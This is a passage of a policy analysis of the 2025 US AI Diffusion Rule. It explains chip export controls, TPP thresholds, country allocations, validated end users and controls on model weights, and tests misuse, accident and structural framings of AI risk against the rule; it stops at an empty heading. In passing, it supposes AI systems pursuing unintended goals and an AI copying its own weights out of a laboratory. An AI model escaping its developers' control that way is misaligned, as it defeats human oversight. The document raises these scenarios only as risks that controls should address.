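# The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, its withdrawal, and what they show about the reasons for controlling AI chips

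## Chip export controls and three explanations of AI risk

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 15, 2025, in the Biden administration's last week. The rule capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy, and it placed export controls on the most capable AI models unless their developers had published them. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally removed most of it while adding new controls.

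The rule is an example of compute governance, which means steering the development of AI by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centers it needs. People support compute governance for different reasons. Some fear that a hostile state or a terrorist group will use AI to do damage. Others fear that AI systems will behave in ways their developers did not intend, or that competition between states and firms will push everyone into dangerous choices. If controls on computing power address all of these fears about equally well, nobody has to settle which is the gravest before acting. The 2025 rule and its withdrawal offer a way to check whether they do, because the official reason for controlling chips changed within a few months.

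### How an export control works

US export law mostly works through licenses, which sellers must get from BIS to export certain goods to certain places, to certain buyers or for certain uses. The Export Administration Regulations list these goods, each under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The most advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The list also covers software and technical knowledge. The rules still apply after the first sale, so a foreign company that passes a controlled chip on to a buyer in a third country may need a license just as the American exporter did.

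BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups A:5 and A:6 cover allies and partners. A country can belong to several groups. For chips, BIS treats Macau as if it were in D:5.

An exporter who needs a license may still get one, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes in advance the policy it will use to review applications. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless something specific counts against it, while under a presumption of denial the applicant has to show why it should be granted. The October 2023 rule applied both policies to the same chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Sellers could expect approval for shipments to Saudi Arabia and denial for shipments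 to China. The presumption of denial also applied if the customer in Saudi Arabia had a Chinese parent company.

License exceptions allow some shipments without a license if the seller meets fixed conditions. One exception from the 2023 rule, Notified Advanced Computing, covers weaker data center chips and the most powerful gaming chips. To use it for China, a seller must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before the first shipment and wait up to 25 days for an answer, and may not sell to a military user. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) added a companion exception for destinations of less concern, which requires no notice.

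These controls would achieve little if they applied only inside the United States. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them, and a chip can travel from Taiwan to Shanghai without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule applies US law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American software and machines, so the rule reaches nearly every advanced chip. Since 2023, the version for AI chips has applied anywhere in the world when a party to the deal belongs to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

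### Measuring a chip

A law on "advanced" chips has to define the word. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security settled on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can in theory perform each second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because chip makers count each step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by length makes the results comparable. For example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

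The standard example is the H100, for several years the workhorse of AI training. Nvidia, its designer, advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. This figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut by which the chip skips numbers that are zero, and BIS does not count the shortcut. Without it the speed is half as high, 1,979 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's figure already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so all that remains is to multiply by the bit length:

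1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result. An H100 therefore has more than three times the 4,800 TPP at which BIS places a chip in its strictest category.

TPP is a single number, so it can be added up over a shipment, a data center or a country. The regulations as of August 2026, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required license applicants to state the total TPP of all chips in the application. Such totals soon run into the millions, and analysts usually divide them by 15,832 to express them in H100-equivalents. The slower version of the H100, which fits into an ordinary server slot, has a TPP of 12,104 and counts as about three quarters of an H100-equivalent.

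TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also includes memory and the speed of the links between chips as measures of chip quality. Two chips with equal TPP can therefore differ considerably in how well they train a model. BIS added a second measure, performance density, to address a different loophole. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, and it identifies small chips that each stay under the TPP limit but match a restricted chip when combined.

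### Models, weights and training compute

A modern AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model performs well on the training data. Anyone who has a copy of the finished weights has the model. A model is open (or open-weight) if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, and closed if the developer keeps them on its own servers and sells only access. The difference matters for export control because weights are expensive to produce but nearly free to copy. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips, while Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen.

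Regulators describe the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of operations it took, whereas TPP describes how fast a chip can work. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached by early 2024. A single H100 at its theoretical peak for 8-bit numbers would take about 1,600 years to perform that many operations. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a size Amazon's cloud division had announced by then, would take about a month at that peak, and considerably longer in practice because no training run keeps its chips at their peak.

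### The controls of 2022 to 2024

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers, and the machines that make advanced chips. It used an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency collects comments. Industry complained that BIS had hardly consulted it. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

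BIS gave military reasons for the rule. It said that advanced chips could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted AI in order to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies. A year later, BIS listed specific uses, including unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, hypersonic missile guidance and cyberattacks. In one of the 43 comments on the rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies, an argument that came up again in later years.

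By October 2023 BIS had found several gaps in its controls. Some chips just outside the limits were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. Chinese companies were also buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad with chips they could not have imported. BIS addressed the first problem with the TPP and density thresholds described above. To address the purchases and data centers abroad, it extended the license requirement from China and Macau (added in January 2023) to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the partner groups. The requirement now covered the Gulf states and much of Asia, mostly with a presumption of approval. BIS justified the extension by the risk of diversion, in which controlled chips, or the use of them, pass to a buyer who could not have obtained a license. It had no objection to most of these countries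 themselves.

The same rule required companies headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, to get a license for these chips wherever they wanted to install them, even in an allied country. BIS reasoned that Chinese firms could otherwise set up servers abroad and keep training their models. The rule did not settle how to treat Chinese firms that only rent time on someone else's chips abroad. BIS asked cloud companies for comments on this question, including on a duty to check who their customers are.

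The wider license requirement created work for anyone who wanted to build a large data center in a newly covered country, so in October 2024 BIS opened its validated end user program to data centers. A company that passed a review in advance could then receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment. The program was older, and in 2023 its approved recipients still included the Chinese subsidiary of the American chip designer AMD.

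### Why chips are the point of control

The reasons given for the 2022 and 2023 controls concerned one adversary. Researchers have made a much broader case for controlling chips, most fully in a survey by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. The survey begins with the data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people needed to build an AI system. Governments have great difficulty controlling most of these. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict a single encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed.

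Chips are different, in their view, because they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms make them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and sits in a building that satellites can photograph. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time at once, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm. Chips can be counted and their performance calculated. TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of the processors for AI data centers, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines that TSMC relied on.

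Sastry and colleagues also argue that regulators should oversee the development of AI models as well as their use. Most industries are held responsible for their products once those products are in use, but an AI model is hard to control at that stage because copies run on modest hardware and thieves can steal the weights. Training is easier to oversee because it is large, slow and visible.

The argument rests on facts that can change, as its authors discuss at some length. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for any given ability each year, developers may learn to split training across many smaller sites, and some specialized models, in biology for instance, already need little compute. The authors reply that the most capable systems will still come from the few actors with the most chips, as long as greater scale continues to improve results. Ball (2025), in *A Framework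 for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is more critical of thresholds. He points out that limits based on model size missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to additional training after the main run. He would regulate the frontier companies themselves, whatever they are training. This is a good objection to thresholds set at a fixed number of operations, but a weaker one to chip controls, since those companies also need chips.

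Enforcement is the weaker point. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews the existing rules as an engineer and finds that US and EU compute thresholds relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Export controls depend on someone being able to check what happens to a chip after the sale, detect its diversion through third countries and stop barred users from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud, but the controls provide no way to do this. Meters inside the chip might help, but Ansari cites estimates that they could take up to four years to develop and another four to deploy widely, by which time chipmaking may be less concentrated.

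Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways a government can use its hold on chips: visibility (knowing who trains what), allocation (influencing who gets computing power and how fast the field moves) and enforcement (stopping those who break the rules). Their examples range from a worldwide register of chips to a joint international AI project and to locks that let a large training run start only when several parties agree. The harms they want to prevent are just as varied, and include biological weapons, instability between states and AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. A chip register and an embargo are very different policies, although a quick reading of the survey may suggest that a single tool would serve all these purposes.

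### Misuse, accidents and structure

The usual vocabulary for sorting these harms comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). *Thinking About Risks From AI* argued that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents was incomplete, and added a third category, structural risks. Each of the three can serve as a framing, meaning the explanation of how harm arises that a government gives as its reason for a policy.

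In the misuse framing, harm comes from people or states that deliberately use AI to do damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention faked video for political disruption and small drones that find their own targets. Someone is to blame, and the remedy is to change that person's motives or take away their access.

In the accident framing, harm comes from AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. On this view, the remedies are more careful engineering and systems that are easier to understand and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

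The structural framing attributes harm to causes further back, in how AI changes incentives and power between states or firms, and there may be no single culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the railways of 1914. On one well-known reading, which historians dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize fast and completely or not at all. This helped turn a crisis into a world war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might feel pressed to strike early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. A risk is structural if replacing any one actor with a better one would leave the danger about the same. Reducing it therefore requires collective action, which between states means shared norms or agreements,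 with some way of checking compliance.

The three framings overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example of a structural risk is a fatal accident in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim in time to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jerky ride would make their car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when their new chief executive was said to be considering closing the unit. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts that accidents and structural risks overlap, and warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. In a discussion under the essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished the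 two by blame. He said that people hold Boeing responsible for the crashes of its 737 MAX and still call them accidents, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organization was in the wrong.

This vagueness makes disasters harder to classify, but it matters less for reading a regulation, because the framings lead to different recommendations even where they describe the same event.

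### What each framing predicts about a rule

If the drafters of a chip rule fear misuse, they will want to keep chips from people who might misuse them. Their rule would likely bar certain buyers, limit sales to places from which chips might leak, and require security against theft. They would have little concern about how a trusted American developer trains its models, since they would not see that developer as the danger.

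Drafters who fear accidents see that developer as the source of danger. Deciding which countries may own chips does nothing to prevent a failure in a Californian laboratory. Their rule should require developers to test models before release, report incidents, and notify the government of large training runs. Executive Order 14110 did some of this by requiring developers to report large training runs and share the results of their safety tests.

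Structural concerns call for different policies. If the danger is a race, a rule that slows only a rival does not end the race and may give the rival a reason to try harder. The drawbacks of export controls that Sastry and colleagues list include greater tension between states and a stronger motive to build a domestic chip industry. Drafters with structural concerns would look for limits that also bind their own side, safeguards against computing power becoming concentrated in a few countries or companies, and agreements with rivals that both sides can verify.

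The test follows from these differences and has two steps. The first is to ask which framing each provision of the 2025 rule fits. The second is to see what remained of the provisions once a new administration gave a different official reason, export promotion, the policy of spreading American AI products abroad so that other countries depend on them and not on Chinese ones. Every framing can plausibly justify some control on computing power, and the list of proposals in Sastry and colleagues comes close to showing this. A more ambitious claim is that every framing can justify the same controls. If that were true, a change of official reason should leave the contents of the rules largely unchanged.

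Some provisions fit more than one framing. The main example is the protection of model weights. It guards against theft, which fits the misuse framing, but it would also make it harder for a future AI system to copy itself out of the laboratory, which counts as an accident in the sense used here. Provisions that make sense under only one framing, such as incident reports or a limit on the rule-maker's own country, are stronger evidence for that framing.

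Larger difficulties limit what the episode can prove. It is a single case, and official reasons are not always the real ones. The official reason also changed when a new government came in with its own views on regulation, allies and trade, and that government might have dropped the rule whatever the stated reason had been. BIS controls exports for national security and foreign policy and has no general mandate over how American companies develop AI at home, so an export rule will tend to look like a measure against misuse whatever its drafters fear most. An export rule may also lack a duty to test only because that duty is imposed elsewhere, as it was in Executive Order 14110 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

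The provisions that the new administration dropped are weak evidence about the reasons for controlling AI chips, because a new administration has many motives for undoing its predecessor's work. The provisions it kept, or rebuilt under a different justification, are more informative.

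## January 2025: limits on AI chips for three groups of countries

At the end of 2024, a company in Poland or Malaysia could buy any number of H100s without a US license, because the October 2023 license requirement did not cover those countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the requirement to the whole world, then relaxed it to very different degrees for three groups of countries, which commentators usually call tiers. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, puts the United States and 18 partners in the first tier, Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in the third, and everyone else in the second.

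The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before its official publication. Companies could use its new license exceptions immediately, but they had until May 15 to comply with the new restrictions and until January 2026 to meet the strictest security standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements due on May 15, so no one ever had to comply with most of the restrictions.

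### A license requirement for every country

The new requirement applied to chips in BIS's strictest category, meaning those with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Anyone who shipped such a chip, or a computer containing one, to any destination needed a license or a license exception. So did anyone who transferred the chip to a new owner within a foreign country.

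BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to cover the same destinations, so US export controls applied to a chip made in Taiwan whether it was going to China or Brazil.

Some trade continued much as before. Chips below the strictest category still needed a license only for the countries on the 2023 list. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that Nvidia's H20, one of these weaker chips, did not count toward any country's ceiling. Powerful gaming chips could go anywhere outside the third tier under an existing exception, which BIS extended to the whole world. A new exception covered private companies that develop, assemble or store chips and servers for later sale. A server factory in a second-tier country could therefore import chips without counting toward that country's ceiling, as long as it kept count of what came in and went out, did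 not train AI models on the chips, and sold the finished machines outside the third tier.

### Partners and embargoed countries

The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of these countries could install any number of chips there or in any other first-tier country without a license. It had to sign a certificate once, promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the first tier or rent them to such companies for training the most powerful closed models. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

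BIS looked at where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, as well as where the chips would go. A Swiss company's subsidiary in Munich could not use the exception for partners but could apply for a license and expect to get one, while a Chinese company's subsidiary there could expect a refusal.

The fullest account of what the limits would have meant in practice is *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which Barath Harithas wrote in February 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It notes that the list of partners surprisingly left out Greece, Portugal, Poland and the three Baltic states. All six are NATO members, and Poland and the Baltic states had been among Washington's most energetic supporters since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. BIS had chosen countries whose governments took measures against diversion and whose firms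 it expected to use advanced AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. CSIS suspects that the capacity to enforce export controls decided the doubtful cases. According to Rhodium Group, the rule offered second-tier countries no way to move up.

Almost nothing changed for the third tier. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, about twenty other countries and Macau stayed under the presumption of denial, as did their companies abroad.

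All other countries were in the second tier, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Yemen. The same numerical limits applied to each of them.

### Small purchases

For a university or a mid-sized company in the second tier, the simplest way to get chips was the low-volume exception. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* set its limit at 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year:

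26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H100s

The buyer needed no license but had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The chips had to go directly to their final owner, not through a distributor, and the owner could not use the exception to resell them within the country.

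The regulation, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a company could not get around the per-company limit by having ten subsidiaries buy 1,699 chips each. However, it did not limit the number of unrelated buyers in a country, and chips bought under the per-company limit did not count toward the national ceiling. Thirty unrelated companies could have imported more than 50,000 H100s in one year, slightly more than the ceiling on licensed chips for all of 2025 to 2027. Few second-tier countries had thirty companies that wanted that many chips, but in those that did, total imports could have exceeded the ceiling.

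### The country allocation

Larger orders needed a license, and all licenses for a country counted toward a single allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, for 2025 through 2027 combined. BIS would presume approval until the allocation was used up, then refuse further applications. At the prices CSIS assumed, a full allocation would have cost about $1.25 billion. CSIS estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older and weaker chips.

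The allocation limited the chips in place at any one time. If a data center retired, lost or resold chips, the owner or another company could apply to replace them. Chips imported before 2025 did not count toward the limit. BIS planned to keep a tally for each country on its website.

Since approval depended on who applied first, BIS tried to prevent hoarding. Applicants had to submit an actual purchase order, which could be conditional on the license, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. The licenses generally ran for one year, whereas most export licenses run for four. CSIS still expected a rush of applications, and expected governments to step in and reserve the allocation for national projects.

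A government could double its country's allocation, to about 99,800 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The rule included a list of countries that had done so, which was empty at publication. A company that wanted more than the standard allocation could start the process by naming in its license application the officials in its government whom the United States should contact.

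The size of the country made no difference. India, with 1.4 billion people, received the same 790 million TPP as Malta.

The rule's wording left at least one common case unclear. A German company that wanted to build a data center in Switzerland under an ordinary license could have cited the presumption of approval for companies from partner countries. But its chips would also have been licensed to Switzerland, and BIS was to refuse such licenses once the Swiss allocation had run out.

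### National validated end users

A company that wanted to operate a large data center in a second-tier country could avoid the country allocation by becoming a validated end user. The 2025 rule split this status into national and universal versions.

A national validated end user had approval for one country and needed a separate approval for each additional one. It could hold chips up to a ceiling that rose over time:

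| Period | Ceiling per company and country (TPP) | H100-equivalents, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1st quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, 2nd quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, 3rd quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, 4th quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, 1st quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, 2nd quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, 3rd quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
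| 2026, 4th quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The figures in the right-hand column are so close to round numbers that BIS probably chose the limits in H100s and then converted them into TPP. BIS said it had set the limits about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

Chips sold to a national validated end user did not count toward the country's allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains this with an imaginary company, ABC. While ABC lacks validated status, it needs a license for every purchase, and each license uses up part of the host country's allocation. After BIS approves ABC as a national validated end user, it needs no more licenses, and its purchases count toward its own ceiling instead. A country could have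 any number of such companies. From the second quarter of 2025, each could have held more computing power than all the license holders in the country combined, and by 2027 more than six times as much.

The amount of computing power in a second-tier country therefore depended mainly on how many of its companies BIS would approve. Under the conditions for approval, which AGORA reproduces in full, applicants had to be free of ties to the armed forces and intelligence services of third-tier countries, and to show that they no longer depended on AI chips or advanced networking equipment made by companies from those countries. The equipment condition was a serious obstacle where operators had bought Chinese equipment because it was cheap. Applicants also had to report nearly all investment from third-tier countries and every joint venture with companies there.

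The data centers had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. The rule allowed no windows in the server rooms and required either guards on patrol around the clock or a perimeter alarm that would bring a response within 15 minutes. The company had to report its stock of chips and its current customers twice a year. Applicants had to explain how they would prove that the chips were still in the approved country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby servers.

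One passage of the rule made national status conditional on an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, while another said only that Washington might seek assurances before granting it. The company could lose its status if either government withdrew from such an arrangement.

### Universal validated end users

Universal status was open only to companies based in the first tier, and the big American cloud companies were the obvious candidates. A single approval let them build data centers in every country outside the third tier. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days where appropriate, but made no such commitment for national status. An approved company had to announce each data center in a new location 180 days before the first chips arrived there. The security rules were largely the same as for national validated end users, but CSIS notes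 that large cloud companies already routinely met many of them.

Universal validated end users had no fixed ceiling. BIS limited the shares of their computing power that they could place in different parts of the world:

- No more than 25 percent could be outside the first tier.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any single country outside the first tier.
- If the company was American, no more than 50 percent could be outside the United States.

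The shares were percentages of all the controlled chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. For example, an American cloud company with one million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed at most 250,000 in second-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. To use the full 250,000, it would have had to build in at least four second-tier countries, since three could hold only 210,000. The remaining 250,000 could have gone to first-tier partners such as Japan or the United Kingdom. A French company of the same size would have had to keep 750,000 in the first tier but could have divided them among first-tier countries as it pleased.

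Because the limits were shares of a company's total, a company at its limit in one country could add chips there only if it also added chips elsewhere. Suppose the American company already had 70,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and a customer there wanted another 10,000. For 80,000 to be 7 percent of the total, the total had to rise by about 143,000, to 1,143,000. The company would have had to install about 133,000 H100-equivalents outside Malaysia to add 10,000 there.

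The percentage limits also favored larger companies. A cloud company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could put only 7,000 in any one second-tier country, a tenth of what a competitor with 1 million could. Even that competitor could place fewer in a single country than a national validated end user, whose limit was to rise to 320,000. A universal validated end user would have needed nearly 4.6 million worldwide to place that many in one second-tier country under the 7 percent limit.

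The shares would not have required the industry as a whole to relocate much capacity. The United States already had more than half of the world's AI data center capacity, and the first tier had more than three quarters, according to figures CSIS took from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The limits mattered for companies whose plans depended on one or two second-tier countries.

Chips owned by universal validated end users did not count toward the host country's allocation either. Rhodium Group notes that a second-tier country could get around its ceiling by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted. The country would then have had the computing power within its borders, but an American or allied company would have owned the chips.

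### What a fixed ceiling buys as chips improve

The country allocation stayed at 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, while Nvidia was about to replace the H100 with much faster chips. Its B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 36,000, about 2.3 times that of an H100. The same ceiling therefore allowed fewer than half as many chips. CSIS converted the main limits into B200s and into the still faster GB300:

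| Limit | H100 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer and year | 1,700 | 742 | 449 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 21,988 | 13,193 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 319,874 | 140,666 | 84,400 |

CSIS also projected that a country's allocation would equal about 6,400 of the best chips available in 2027, based on an estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years.

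The ceilings would have shrunk, as CSIS says, in number of chips, but not in computing power. TPP measures arithmetic, and 22,000 B200s can do as much of it as 50,000 H100s. A country that had filled its allocation in 2025 would have had the same computing power in 2027, but its position relative to others would have worsened, because American companies had no ceiling and would have kept buying. As computing power got cheaper, countries that could never have afforded 50,000 H100s might also have reached the limit.

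National validated end users were much better protected, because BIS had set their ceiling to increase eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. A GB300 has a little under four times the TPP of an H100, so a company that filled its first ceiling with 40,000 H100s could have filled its 2027 ceiling with 84,400 GB300s.

### Malaysia

CSIS expected the limits to hit Malaysia hardest. The country had 100 megawatts of data center capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3,500 by 2027, which would rank it third in the world, after the United States and China. Nearly half of the planned capacity was for Nvidia's most advanced chips.

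Malaysia's whole country allocation would have used roughly 62 megawatts, less than 4 percent of the capacity intended for such chips. This estimate uses Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts per 20,000 H100s. The chips for the remaining capacity could have come only through validated end users, or in small lots under the low-volume exception.

Much of the demand came from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. It was to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, enough for about half a million H100s by the same calculation. ByteDance could not expect a license to buy controlled chips. It could still have rented them from a validated end user, but the chips' owner could not let it train a closed model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not prohibit renting out chips to run finished models.

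Oracle, the American software and cloud company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7 percent limit. If Oracle had spent half the money on H100s at $25,000 each, the price implied by CSIS's figures, it would have had 130,000 in Malaysia and needed almost 1.9 million worldwide to stay within the limit. Oracle may have been able to avoid the limit by applying for national status, which had no percentage limit and which BIS said was open, "with certain limitations", to companies from anywhere outside the third tier. But it would have had to give up universal status and apply country by country.

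Local operators had borrowed heavily to build halls with liquid cooling and enough power for the newest chips, and they had to start repaying the loans whether or not they had BIS approval. Older chips would have left most of that equipment unused. CSIS expected many operators to lease their halls to American cloud companies, which could get approval sooner. But those companies could put no more than 7 percent of their computing power in Malaysia.

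### The Gulf, India and Australia

The Gulf states were in the same tier as Malaysia, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licenses since 2023, even for the smallest purchases. The 2025 rule gave their companies the low-volume exception, a published ceiling under which they could expect approval, and a route to national validated status. CSIS counted them among the possible winners in the second tier. It thought the Emirates were especially well placed because their leading AI company, G42, had a partnership with Microsoft and their government had signed a memorandum with the United States.

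The ceilings would have suited the Emirates' immediate plans better than their long-term ones. G42 and its data center company, Khazna, planned 406 megawatts on 13 campuses, enough for about 325,000 H100s if they had used all of it for AI. That is almost exactly the number one national validated end user could have held in 2027. But they also planned 5,000 megawatts across the Middle East, more than ten times as much.

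India, like Malaysia, had previously been free to buy AI chips. It had about 3,000 megawatts of planned data center capacity, and the industrialist Mukesh Ambani had announced a single campus of that size in Gujarat. By the same rough measure, the campus could hold more than two million H100s, about seven times the 2027 ceiling for a national validated end user. American cloud companies accounted for a larger share of data centers in India than in Malaysia, and CSIS thought this would lessen the rule's effect on India. A proposed 4,750-megawatt "AI City" in Brazil faced the same problem as the Gujarat campus.

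Nine of the 18 partner countries had more than 1,000 megawatts of AI data centers planned, compared with four countries in the second tier, and companies from the partner countries could build without a cap on chips. CSIS expected Australia to gain the most from projects moving out of Southeast Asia. Australia had about 3,000 megawatts planned, plenty of its own energy, and three large operators that already built mainly for the big cloud companies. An American company that had reached the 7 percent limit in Malaysia could have put its next data center in Sydney, limited only by the rule that half its computing power stay in the United States.

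## January 2025: controls on the weights of closed frontier models

Limits on chips hold back a country that wants to train its own advanced AI model far more than one that obtains a finished model, because a few dozen chips are enough to run it. The 2025 rule therefore covered model weights as well as chips, under a new category on the control list, ECCN 4E091. According to *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, this was the first export control category for the weights of AI models. BIS gave up enforcement before compliance was required, so the only evidence of how the category would have worked is its text and what developers did later.

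### Which models needed a license

ECCN 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The count included fine-tuning, which is additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular use, but not the collection and preparation of training data. Anyone sending such weights abroad, or passing them to a new holder within a foreign country, needed a license or a license exception, even for Canada or Japan.

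BIS said it had not set the threshold lower because companies already stored smaller models worldwide and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS's examples included step-by-step instructions for chemical or biological weapons and AI agents that could carry out advanced cyberattacks. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available.

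Users headquartered outside the first tier faced a presumption of denial. BIS argued that a single leak could do extreme and lasting damage, because a terrorist group with a copy of the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and that one leak could lead to many more. BIS was less clear about partner countries. In one passage of its explanation, it described a presumption of denial for every application, but in another it described a presumption of approval for the first tier. The regulation, in AGORA's copy, contains only the presumption of denial for users headquartered outside the first tier.

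US export law normally treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. BIS waived the weights license requirement for permanent employees of first-tier companies, so an American laboratory would not have needed licenses to give its Indian or Chinese researchers access.

### Partner companies and models trained abroad

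Companies based in the first tier could receive covered weights without a license under the same exception that let them buy chips. They could store the weights in any country outside the third tier if the facility met the rule's security standards.

For weights, the home country of the company that held them mattered more than where they were stored. A bank in Zurich that wanted a copy of a covered American model on its own servers could have expected a refusal, because Switzerland was in the second tier. But Microsoft could have stored the same model in its own Zurich data center and let the bank use it from there.

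BIS also extended US export law to models trained abroad, through a new version of the foreign direct product rule. It treated a data center as a plant, the chips inside as major components of the plant, and the model as the plant's product. A model above the threshold was subject to US export law if the chips used to train it were subject to that law and belonged to the listed categories. A French company that trained a large closed model on H100s in France would have needed a license or an exception to send the weights to Brazil. This would have remained true even if the company had later trained the model further on other chips.

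This claim of jurisdiction was bold and hard to enforce, because a French developer might copy a file of model weights to its own server in Brazil without involving any American company. Shipments of chips from a Taiwanese factory are easier to control, since a chip is a physical product that can be traced and its designer is usually an American company with a reason to cooperate.

### Published weights and the rising threshold

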